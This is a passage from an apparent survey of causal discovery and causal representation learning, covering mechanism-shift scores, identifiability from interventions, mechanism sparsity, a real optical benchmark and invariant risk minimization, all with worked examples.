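$$\mathrm{MSS}(G) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \sum_{e<e'} \mathbf{1}\Big[P^{e}\big(X_j \mid \mathbf{PA}_j^{G}\big) \neq P^{e'}\big(X_j \mid \mathbf{PA}_j^{G}\big)\Big]$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are environments and $\mathbf{PA}_j^{G}$ are the causes of $X_j$ according to $G$. The bracket contributes 1 if the two conditional distributions differ and 0 if they are the same. The method then keeps the graphs in the equivalence class with the lowest score. For the three environments in the umbrella example, the counts are:

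| Pair of environments | Rain causes umbrellas | Umbrellas cause rain |
|---|---|---|
| Original and wet season | 1 | 2 |
| Original and coin toss | 1 | 2 |
| Wet season and coin toss | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

Earlier methods pooled all the environments into one data set, added the environment label as a variable and tested which mechanisms depended on it. That approach fails here because both mechanisms depend on the label whichever causal direction is assumed, so each direction gets a count of two. Adding environments makes this worse, because if each mechanism has an even chance of changing in each environment, only about one in 1,000 will stay unchanged across ten. Two environments can still differ in only a few mechanisms, and comparing environments in pairs preserves this information.

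The score comes with a guarantee under faithfulness, independent changes and a restriction on hidden causes. No graph scores lower than the true one, because a change in a variable's true mechanism also appears when we condition on any other set of causes. Now suppose that each mechanism differs between two environments with probability $\rho$. For $n$ environments and an equivalence class of $M$ graphs, the true graph is the only one with the lowest score with probability at least

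$$1 - M\big(1 - \rho(1-\rho)\big)^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

The product $\rho(1-\rho)$ is largest at $\rho = 0.5$, so the guarantee is strongest when each mechanism changes about half the time, not when changes are rare. For two variables, the bound reaches 95% with 26 environments if $\rho$ is 0.5, and with 80 if $\rho$ is 0.1 or 0.9. The bound is loose, and a single pair of environments is enough for two variables if we know that only one mechanism changed.

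Perry and colleagues tested the score on random graphs with six variables. In simulations with a perfect test for changes and half of the mechanisms shifting in each environment, the score identified the whole graph given enough environments, while the pooled method identified at best the equivalence class. The score needed more environments when shifts were very rare or very common, as the bound predicts.

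Among the real statistical tests, one for linear correlation did noticeably worse than the nonlinear ones, because the simulated mechanisms were mostly nonlinear. An older method that counts changes in linear regression coefficients nevertheless performed nearly as well as the best version of the score. These simulations support the theory, but they can't show that shifts are sparse in practice, because Perry and colleagues chose how many mechanisms to change.

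### Independent changes instead of few changes

Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2023), in *Learning Causal Models under Independent Changes*, combine description length with mechanism changes. For each variable, their method, LINC, sorts the environments into groups that share a mechanism. It fits one Gaussian process, a flexible kind of curve, to each group. The code length for a variable $X_i$ with supposed causes $X_S$ in one group is

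$$L = \min_f \big(-\log P(X_i \mid X_S) + \lVert f \rVert^2\big) + R(X_S)$$

where the first term measures the misfit of the curve $f$, the second its complexity, and $R$ is a further penalty that depends on the supposed causes. LINC adds up these lengths over all groups and variables, and searches for the graph and grouping with the smallest total. This resembles the two-environment calculation, with curves instead of tables of probabilities.

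The method assumes that changes are independent, not that they are sparse. Knowing which hospitals share one mechanism therefore gives no information about which hospitals share another. Mameche and colleagues prove that, under independence and several other assumptions, the probability of recovering the true graph tends to 1 as the number of environments grows.

In the tests reported in its paper, LINC still performed well when every mechanism changed in every environment, and also when none did. The umbrella code produces a tie in both cases. LINC can do better because it assumes that each effect is a smooth function of its causes plus independent noise, which usually fits in only one direction. Its success in these two cases is therefore evidence for that assumption, not for learning from sparse shifts.

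Wendong and colleagues raise a related objection to the claim that such scores identify the true graph by favoring short descriptions. They argue that any proof that data identify a graph amounts to showing that only one graph in the model class gives the best fit. On that view, the restrictions on the model class make the graph identifiable, and looking for a short description is only a way to find it. The objection seems right about guarantees for unlimited data, but the choice of code can still matter a lot with small samples.

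*SpaceTime* (2025) extends the approach to time series, where mechanisms may differ between places and change over time. It uses the same kind of code based on Gaussian processes.

### How sparse are real shifts?

Perry et al. and Mameche et al. both tested their methods on measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells, taken under several experimental conditions. Both teams started from the equivalence class of a network published by biologists, so their methods only had to choose edge directions.

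In the comparison by Mameche and colleagues, LINC matched the published direction for 14 of 17 arrows, and the Mechanism Shift Score matched it for 12. Independent coin tosses would give 12 or more matches about 7% of the time and 14 or more about 0.6%. Perry and colleagues point out that the mismatches in their own analysis involved arrows whose direction is disputed or that may belong to feedback loops.

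This is modest evidence that mechanism changes reveal causal direction in real data. It provides little evidence about sparsity, because the tests checked the directions of arrows, not how many mechanisms changed. The experimenters also chose stimulants and inhibitors to act on particular parts of the system, so these shifts are probably sparser than accidental ones. But even deliberate interventions can affect more than their target. Mameche and colleagues note that CRISPR gene editing is known to have severe effects on genes other than the intended one.

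Sparsity is hard to measure directly because counting the changed mechanisms requires knowing the causal graph. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity assumption is "not easily verifiable". The number of changes detected also depends on sample size, since a small sample reveals only large changes. They see this as an advantage, because their method can work even when every mechanism changes, as long as only a few changes are large enough to detect.

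Whether shifts are sparse also depends on the choice of variables. Perry and colleagues suggest that a description in terms of microscopic physical laws would have no mechanism shifts, while every mechanism would shift in a model with very few variables, because it omits so many causes. Sparse shifts would then be a feature of models at an intermediate level of detail. If so, asking how sparse shifts are in general makes little sense, and the hypothesis becomes partly a criterion for choosing good variables.

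*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys, builds the hypothesis into its model through a prior that gives each mechanism a low expected probability of shifting in a new domain. This is a reasonable way to use the hypothesis, but finding few shifts with such a model would be weak evidence for it.

### Hidden causes and apparent shifts

A hidden common cause can make these methods find an arrow where there is none. Suppose $H$ is hidden and affects both $X$ and $Y$, which do not affect each other:

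$$X = H + \varepsilon_X \qquad Y = H + \varepsilon_Y$$

$H$ and the noise terms have variance 1 in the first environment. In the second, the variance of $\varepsilon_X$ rises to 3. If we treat $Y$ as the cause, only $P(X \mid Y)$ changes. If we treat $X$ as the cause, $P(X)$ changes, and $P(Y \mid X)$ also changes because the slope for predicting $Y$ from $X$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The Mechanism Shift Score is therefore 1 for $Y \to X$ and 2 for $X \to Y$, so choosing the lower score selects $Y \to X$, even though $Y$ does not cause $X$.

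Perry and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that hidden common causes can vary between environments but not within one, an assumption they describe as stringent. It would hold for a national law that affects everyone in a country equally, but not for a patient's undiagnosed illness.

For linear models, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes methods that compare the covariance matrices of different environments, which cancels any hidden influence that is the same in all of them. In the example, the variance of $X$ rises by 2 while its covariance with $Y$ stays at 1. If $X$ affected $Y$ with slope $b$, the covariance would have risen by $2b$, so $b$ must be zero. To find out whether $Y$ affects $X$, we would also need an environment in which the noise in $Y$ changes. These methods therefore need sufficiently varied shifts, and they fail if the hidden influence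 shifts too.

A mechanism can also appear to change when only the range of observed values has changed. If $Y = X^2$, a straight line fitted to values of $X$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 has slope 1, while one fitted between 2 and 3 has slope 5. A method that assumes straight lines would count this as a mechanism change. A more flexible method might not be able to tell whether the mechanism changed, because the two environments share no values of $X$. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) points out that a mechanism change can be tested where the ranges overlap, but conclusions in less clear cases depend strongly on prior assumptions.

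Another option is to include the hidden cause in the code. *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) compares the description lengths of four candidate models for the relationship between two variables, and estimates hidden common causes from the data. An estimated hidden cause that copied $X$ would fit the data best but would not give the shortest description, because the description length also increases with the complexity of the functions.

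## Recovering hidden causal variables from interventions, from 2019

The methods for learning causal graphs all start from a list of variables. If the data are pixels, or counts for each gene in each cell, the learner first has to infer the variables with simple mechanisms, such as the position of a ball or the activity of some process in the cell. This problem is called causal representation learning.

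The standard model has hidden variables $z_1, \dots, z_d$ and a mixing function $f$, which turns them into the observation $x = f(z)$. The task is to find a disentangled representation of the hidden variables and the causal arrows between them. Most of the theory assumes that different hidden states produce different observations, so each observation determines the hidden state behind it. The task is still difficult because $f$ and the causal model are both unknown, and only their combined output $x$ is observed.

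### Why looking for independent factors fails

Many earlier methods trained on a single unlabelled data set and looked for statistically independent coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2019, proved that this cannot work without further assumptions. Suppose there are at least two hidden variables, all continuous and independent of each other. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $g$ such that $g(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though every coordinate of $g(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$:

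$$P(g(z) \leq u) = P(z \leq u) \ \text{ for all } u, \qquad \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost all } z$$

If $f$ produces the data from $z$, then applying the inverse of $g$ followed by $f$ produces the same data from $g(z)$. A learner that is given only $x$ therefore has no evidence that favours $z$ over the completely mixed $g(z)$.

The simplest case is a rotation. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, then so are $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. For other distributions, one can transform each coordinate to a standard normal, rotate, and then undo the first transformation. All three steps are invertible, and the last one restores the original distribution.

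The theorem covers only independent hidden variables, but dependent ones are no easier to recover. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) points out that when all the relationships are linear, one can always replace the hidden variables with their noise terms, which are independent, and adjust the mixing to compensate. Data from one environment therefore cannot show that the hidden variables affect each other. If the variables were observed, the same data would at least narrow the graph down to an equivalence class.

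Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such methods work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images whose true factors were known, using six methods, six strengths of regularization and 50 random seeds. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses an image into a few numbers while the other reconstructs the image from them. The variants are also trained to make these numbers independent of one another.

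On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Because of the seed, a model trained with a bad setting could score higher than one trained with a good setting, and Locatello and colleagues found no way to reliably identify the good runs without labels. When they picked settings using one score on one data set and tested them using a different score on another data set, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time.

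Models with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples. This is weak evidence against the value of disentanglement, because few of these models were well disentangled. The scores are also imperfect. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that different scores do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

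### One hard intervention per hidden variable

Interventions supply the missing information because they change the distribution of the hidden variables while the mixing stays the same. Squires and colleagues worked out the linear case. They use data from one environment without interventions and from others that each have an intervention on one hidden variable. The target of each intervention is unknown.

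We can follow the argument with an example adapted from their paper. There are two hidden variables, $Z_2$ causes $Z_1$, and both noise terms have variance 1:

$$Z_2 = \varepsilon_2 \qquad Z_1 = -Z_2 + \varepsilon_1$$

The learner observes $X_1 = -2Z_1 + 2Z_2$ and $X_2 = 2Z_1 - Z_2$. It has to find the correct solution, $Z_1 = 0.5X_1 + X_2$ and $Z_2 = X_1 + X_2$.

The method compares precision matrices. The precision matrix $\Theta$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the observations, and in a linear model it is a sum with one term for each hidden variable:

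$$\Theta = \sum_{i} r_i r_i^\top$$

Here $r_i$ lists the weights that turn the observations into the noise term of $Z_i$, scaled to variance 1. In the example, $\varepsilon_1 = Z_1 + Z_2 = 1.5X_1 + 2X_2$, so $r_1 = (1.5, 2)$, and similarly $r_2 = (1, 1)$.

An intervention on $Z_i$ changes only $r_i$, so the other terms cancel when we subtract one environment's precision matrix from another's. If $Z_i$ has no causes, its new $r_i$ is a multiple of the old one, so the difference has rank 1, meaning it involves a single direction. If $Z_i$ has causes, the difference generally has rank 2.

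Suppose one intervention lowers the variance of $Z_2$ to 1/4. Then $r_2$ becomes $(2, 2)$, and

$$\Theta_{\text{after}} - \Theta_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank is 1, so the target has no causes among the hidden variables. Since the direction is $(1, 1)$, the target is $X_1 + X_2$, up to scale.

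Suppose another intervention cuts $Z_1$ off from $Z_2$ and gives it variance 1. The difference from the original precision matrix now has rank 2, so this target has a cause, which must be $Z_2$. The two hidden variables are independent after the intervention, so the new precision matrix is a term for $Z_1$ alone plus some multiple of the matrix of ones. Only one multiple leaves a remainder of rank 1:

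$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This gives $Z_1 = 0.5X_1 + X_2$, as required. With more hidden variables, the procedure starts with those that have no causes, removes their directions from the remaining differences, and repeats until it has found every variable.

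The last step needs a hard intervention. If the intervention had only weakened the effect of $Z_2$ on $Z_1$, the remainder would have been a mixture of the two variables. With soft interventions, Squires and colleagues recover which variables are upstream of which others, but not which influences are direct. They also have to exclude soft interventions that change only the noise variance of a variable that has causes, because the difference then has rank 1 and the variable appears to have no causes.

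Requiring one intervention for every hidden variable is demanding, but the theorem can fail with fewer. If we had only the intervention on $Z_2$, we could take $1.5X_1 + 2X_2$, which is the noise term $\varepsilon_1$, as the first hidden variable and $X_1 + X_2$ as the second. This model has no arrow between the variables, and it fits both environments exactly. Squires and colleagues prove that $d$ hidden variables need $d$ interventions in the worst case, one more than if the variables were observed.

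A preference for short descriptions would not help here, because the wrong model is shorter. It needs the same parameters as the right one, minus the strength of the arrow. In the umbrella example, brevity and a single shift were enough to pick the right causal direction, but when the variables are hidden, the same combination can favour the wrong variables.

In simulations with five hidden and ten observed variables, the errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. Squires and colleagues also used measurements of 90,000 lung cancer cells with 83 different mutations of the gene KRAS. They fitted a model to 100 genes and ten of the mutations, simulated new data from it, and recovered its parameters from samples of 1 million to 100 million, at least 11 times the size of the real data set. The hidden variables of the real cells are unknown, so they present their analysis of those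 cells only as an illustration of a possible workflow.

### Mechanism sparsity

The linear method relies only on fit, while mechanism sparsity regularization also favors models with few causal arrows. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea, and *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more general theory.

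Their running example is a scene with a tree, a ball and a robot that someone steers by remote control. The learner sees a sequence of images $x^t$ and the control signals, or actions, $a^t$. The positions of the three objects are the hidden variables $z^t$. The model is

$$x^t = f(z^t) + n^t \qquad P(z^t \mid \text{past}) = \prod_{i} P\big(z_i^t \mid \mathbf{PA}_i^z, \mathbf{PA}_i^a\big)$$

where $n^t$ is noise, $\mathbf{PA}_i^z$ contains earlier hidden variables that affect $z_i$, and $\mathbf{PA}_i^a$ contains earlier actions that do. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible one. The main restriction is that hidden variables do not affect each other within a time step. That is reasonable if the camera takes pictures fast enough, but not if the time between images is long.

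An action can also be a label for an intervention. An arrow from the label to $z_i$ then means that the intervention changes the mechanism of $z_i$, so the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis amounts to assuming that there are few such arrows. Learning requires knowing which images came from the same intervention, but not which variables the intervention affected. The intervention can be hard or soft and can have several targets.

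For training, Lachapelle and colleagues use a variational autoencoder and give every possible arrow a learned probability $p_{ij}$. The objective is

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[\text{fit to the data}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \leq \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the number of arrows allowed. Training starts with every arrow allowed and lowers the limit gradually over the first half of the run, because the other parameters need time to adjust. Earlier versions used a penalty for each arrow instead of a limit, which was harder to tune.

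A limit on arrows can separate variables that a learner might otherwise mix. Suppose the remote control affects only the robot's position $z_R$ and not the ball's position $z_B$. A learner might mix the two positions into the coordinates $(z_R + z_B)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_R - z_B)/\sqrt{2}$. If the noise in both positions is normal with equal variance, these coordinates can fit the images as well as the original positions. But the remote control affects both coordinates, so the model needs two arrows from it instead of one.

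In general, let $v$ be the function that converts the learned coordinates into the true ones, and let $J_v$ be its matrix of derivatives. Lachapelle and colleagues show that

$$\hat{\Lambda} = J_v^\top \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda_{i\ell} = \frac{\partial^2 \log P(z^t \mid \text{past})}{\partial z_i\, \partial a_\ell}$$

where $\hat{\Lambda}$ is the same quantity for the learned model. $\Lambda_{i\ell}$ is zero if there is no arrow from action $\ell$ to variable $i$. If $J_v$ mixes the coordinates, it usually puts nonzero entries into $\hat{\Lambda}$ where $\Lambda$ has zeros, and each of these requires an extra arrow. A model with as few arrows as the true one therefore cannot mix the coordinates freely.

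### When the sparsest model has the wrong variables

The theorem assumes that each action affects its targets in sufficiently varied ways. Suppose an action always moves the ball twice as far as the robot, whatever its strength. A model with a single coordinate along this joint motion can then represent the action's effect with one arrow, whereas a model with the true variables needs two. The sparsest model therefore uses the wrong variables.

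The same problem can arise with arrows across time. Lachapelle and colleagues give a general counterexample, but a simple one involves two adjoining rooms. Suppose that every hour, each room's deviation from its usual temperature becomes 0.8 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the other room's previous value, plus noise of equal size in each room. Describing the rooms separately takes four arrows. But the sum of the two deviations becomes 0.9 times its previous value plus noise, and their difference becomes 0.7 times its previous value plus noise. Each depends only on its own past, so describing the rooms by the sum and difference takes only two arrows.

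If one room has a heater, the description by rooms has five arrows and the description by sum and difference has four, so counting arrows favours the second. The second description predicts just as well, but opening a window in one room would change both of its mechanisms. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires the effects of the past to vary with the state of the system, which they never do in a linear model with constant noise.

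### The graph condition and partial recovery

Even if actions and past states have sufficiently varied effects, the arrows must distinguish the variables from one another. With actions alone, a variable $z_i$ can stay mixed with the learned coordinate for $z_j$ only if every action that affects $z_i$ also affects $z_j$. With arrows across time, every cause of $z_i$ must also be a cause of $z_j$, and every effect of $z_i$ an effect of $z_j$. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that all the variables separate if, for every $i$,

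$$\Big(\bigcap_{j \in \mathbf{Ch}_i^z} \mathbf{PA}_j^z\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcap_{j \in \mathbf{PA}_i^z} \mathbf{Ch}_j^z\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcap_{\ell \in \mathbf{PA}_i^a} \mathbf{Ch}_\ell^a\Big) = \{i\}$$

where $\mathbf{Ch}$ denotes the variables that a given variable or action affects. In words, no other variable shares all of $z_i$'s effects, all of its causes and all of the actions that affect it. When the condition fails for some variables, the theory predicts which ones may stay mixed:

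| Arrows | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|
| One action, which affects only the robot | The robot; the other two coordinates may mix all three objects |
| Three actions, each affecting a different pair of objects | All three objects |
| Each object affects its own future, the tree affects the robot and the ball, and the robot affects the ball | All three objects |
| The same, but the ball also affects the robot, which follows it | The tree; the robot and the ball may stay mixed |

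In the second row, each object responds to a different pair of actions, although no single action isolates an object. Without any actions, all the variables can be separated if each one affects its own future and no two affect each other in both directions.

This is the clearest case so far in which a preference similar to brevity selects the right variables. Wendong and colleagues' objection, that restrictions on the model class are mainly responsible, is weaker here, because mixed and unmixed coordinates can fit equally well even with unlimited data, and the choice between them depends on the number of arrows. One could still call the limit on arrows a restriction on the model class, but it restricts the class to graphs with short descriptions. However, the number of arrows is only part of a description length, because the mixing function can be arbitrarily complicated without penalty.

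### Tests of mechanism sparsity

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, with a random neural network as the mixing function. They matched each learned coordinate to a hidden variable and averaged the correlations. In one data set that meets the assumptions, the average was 0.70 without the limit on arrows and 0.98 with it. A rival method that also used the actions reached 0.59. All three representations contained nearly all the information about the hidden variables, so they differed almost entirely in how well they separated those variables.

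In a data set where the actions' effects on their targets did not vary enough, the sparsity limit raised the average from 0.62 to 0.86. When the data had arrows only across time and their effects did not vary enough, the limit made no difference. The theory is therefore a fairly good predictor of when sparsity helps.

These runs used the true number of arrows as the limit, which a user would not know in practice. A procedure for choosing the limit without labels picked the value with the most accurate graph in three out of four data sets, both when full separation was possible and when it was not. There is still little evidence that these methods work on camera images like those in the example. In 2021, Lachapelle and colleagues described their image experiments as unfinished, and the tests in the 2026 paper use vectors of numbers, not images.

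Lopez and colleagues (2023) applied mechanism sparsity to single cells in which experimenters had perturbed individual genes. According to Lachapelle and colleagues, the resulting model adapted to new interventions faster than models with entangled coordinates. This suggests the representation is useful, but it does not show that its coordinates match real processes in the cell. Checking that would require measuring those processes.

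### What later theorems assume and deliver

Other researchers have relaxed the linear assumptions. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, allow more hidden variables than observed ones by using statistics beyond the covariance matrix, such as skewness. Squires and colleagues describe results for nonlinear mixing by Liu and colleagues (2022) and Ahuja and colleagues (2022). Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, summarize another result by Buchholz and colleagues (2023).

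| Theorem | Mixing | Hidden variables | Interventions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear effects | One hard intervention per variable, unknown targets | Variables and graph |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear effects | One soft intervention per variable, unknown targets | Which variables are upstream of which |
| Leyes Carreno and colleagues | Linear | Linear effects; can outnumber the observed variables | One hard intervention per variable | Parameters of the model |
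| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Nonlinear effects allowed | One per variable, fixing its value | Variables and graph |
| Liu and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear effects, normal noise, no more arrows than variables | Two hard interventions per variable | Variables and graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear effects, normal noise | One per variable | Variables and graph |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | Nonlinear | Effects only across time steps | Hard or soft, several targets at once, unknown targets | Variables, except for predictable mixtures |

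With nonlinear mixing, the results that allow one hidden variable to affect another at the same moment require each intervention to target a single variable. Lachapelle and colleagues allow interventions with several targets, but in data without a time dimension, their assumptions imply that the hidden variables do not affect each other. They describe their result as a step towards a theorem that would allow both interventions with several targets and effects between hidden variables at the same moment.

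The requirement that each intervention target a single hidden variable is hard to plan for, because the experimenter does not yet know what the hidden variables are. Squires and colleagues suggest exposing cells to many small molecules and keeping the ones that act selectively. They also provide a statistical test of whether the data are consistent with interventions on single variables.

### A test on a real optical system

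All these guarantees assume unlimited data and successful training. Gamella and colleagues tested three methods on a simple real device, a tunnel containing a light source, two rotating polarizing filters and a camera. The five hidden variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters set all five, so they know the true values and can impose any causal relations among them.

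An ordinary network trained with the correct answers can reliably recover all five variables from the images, so the images contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues also built a simulator that produces similar images and sensor readings without noise, to test whether a failure comes from the real device or from the method.

The dataset collected for the method of Buchholz and colleagues has 10,000 images without interventions and, for each of the five variables, 10,000 images with an intervention on that variable. The other method in the table, CITRIS, by Lippe and colleagues (2022), learns from sequences of images and uses information about which variable each intervention changed.

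| Method and measure | Real tunnel | Simulator | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues: average correlation with the true variables | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Buchholz and colleagues: errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS: share of variance in each variable that its own coordinates explain | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS: highest share that coordinates for another variable explain | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

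The first method worked fairly well on the simulated images and failed on the real ones, where five runs produced very different graphs. The real images differ mainly in their noise. The light source flickers, the camera adds its own noise, and the filters change the strength of both. The theory behind the method covers at most noise that is simply added to the image, and the noise in the tunnel is not of that kind.

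CITRIS failed about equally on both kinds of images, so real noise cannot be the main explanation. Gamella and colleagues could not determine the cause. They left out a criterion that the original study used to choose among trained models, because it requires the true hidden variables. This may have worsened the results, but a practitioner would not have those variables either.

The remaining method, by Yao and colleagues (2024), looks for hidden variables that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the colours from the images and the light sensors, but failed to recover the angle of a filter from the images and a sensor that measures this angle almost directly. The network that processed the images had not learned the angle, even though a network with the same architecture could learn it from labelled examples.

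These failures are unlikely to be simple programming errors, because Gamella and colleagues used the original code where they could, reproduced earlier synthetic results, searched widely for good settings and consulted some of the methods' authors. They still can't rule out that other network architectures or more data would help. Their test covers only the mixing, because they imposed the causal relations themselves. They did not test mechanism sparsity, whose theorem allows for noise in the observations only if it is added to the image, so it would not cover the tunnel either.

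## Testing whether causal and invariant models withstand distribution shift, from 2019

A predictor may be robust without recovering the hidden causal variables. To recognize a cow on a beach, a model needs features whose relation to the label stays the same when the background changes, but it doesn't have to represent the position of every object in the photograph. Since 2019, researchers have tried to learn such features directly and compared the results with empirical risk minimization, the ordinary method of minimizing average error on the pooled training data.

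### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction searches through subsets of given variables, so it is of little use when the inputs are pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the subsets with learned features. A network $\Phi$ turns each input into features, and a final layer $w$ turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

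$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

The constraint requires a single final layer to be the best one in every training environment. If a feature's relation to the label varies between environments, the best final layer varies too, so no single layer satisfies the constraint.

The paper's main example again uses rainfall $X_1$, the river's level $Y$ and the gauge reading $X_2$. The gauge noise has variance 1, while rainfall and the noise in the river's level both have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one region and 20 in the other. The best slope for predicting the level from rainfall alone is 1 in both regions. With both predictors, the best slopes are 0.09 for rainfall and 0.91 for the gauge in the first region, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Only the rainfall predictor is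 useful and invariant. Invariant causal prediction would select no predictors, because the size of the rainfall predictor's errors differs between the regions, whereas the new objective only requires the average prediction to be right.

The constraint is hard to enforce because it puts one optimization inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the final layer at the number 1 and add a penalty:

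$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

This version is called IRMv1. The gradient is zero in an environment if slightly scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss there, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the river example, we can solve for the linear predictors $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$ that incur no penalty. They have to satisfy

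$$\sigma^2\big(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2\big) + v_2^2 = 0$$

in both regions. Since $\sigma^2$ differs, both the bracket and $v_2^2$ must be zero, so $v_2 = 0$ and $v_1$ is either 0 or 1. The only candidates are the rainfall predictor and a predictor that ignores its inputs, and the first has the lower error.

Two environments are enough here, but the general theorem for linear models requires more than $d - r + d/r$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation. For $d = 100$ and $r = 10$, that is more than 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear features. They expected two environments to be enough in many practical cases.

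### The coloured digits

The best-known test of the method uses handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that a random 25% of labels are flipped. Each digit is red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

A perfect digit recognizer is right 75% of the time in both training and test. Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training, so a model that minimizes average error should follow colour whenever it conflicts with shape, and would then be right on 10% of the test images. In the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, ordinary training reached 87% accuracy on the training data and 17% on the test data, while IRMv1 reached 71% and 67%.

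This is a large improvement, and it came from two environments that differed only modestly. Later attempts were less successful. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports these losses on a coloured-digit task with two ways of enforcing the constraint:

| Method | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary training | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| IRMv1, first way | 0.69 | 0.69 |
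| IRMv1, second way | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| The paper's own variant, second way | 0.63 | 0.64 |

A model that assigns every image a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. It also incurs no penalty, because its output before conversion to a probability is zero, and scaling zero changes nothing. IRMv1 avoided the large error of ordinary training here, probably because it learned almost nothing.

In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRMv1 did no better than ordinary training on another coloured-digit task, although a model given greyscale images solved it perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles, so that colour, rather than shape, had the stable relation to the label. IRMv1's failures were clearest in that version. The paper attributes them partly to the penalty, which is a much weaker condition than the original constraint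 when the features are nonlinear.

### Too few environments

Other failures would remain even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the input is a mixture of two kinds of features. The invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features are normally distributed around $y\mu_e$ with variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment.

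If the mixing is linear and there are more than $d_e$ environments, invariant risk minimization finds the predictor that uses only invariant features. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features too. The reason is that a weighted sum of environmental features, with weights $p$, has the same relation to the label in every training environment if

$$\frac{p \cdot \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} \ \text{ is the same for all } e$$

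Each environment adds one linear equation, and there are $d_e$ weights to choose. A solution therefore usually exists until the environments outnumber the features.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photographs of cows ($y = 1$) and camels ($y = -1$), and the environmental features are the background's greenness and brightness, each with variance 1. Their class averages are $(2y, y)$ in one country and $(y, 2y)$ in another. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the countries, but their sum has average $3y$ and variance 2 in both. A model that uses only this sum is right 98% of the time. If the animal's shape has average $y$ and variance 1, a model that uses only shape is right 84% of the time, so the background model scores better on the objective. In a third country, where the averages are $(-y, -y)$, the background model is right only 8% of the time.

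The coloured digits, with two environments and one environmental feature, are close to the easiest case for this theory. Photographs have many environmental features, and few data sets have thousands of labelled environments.

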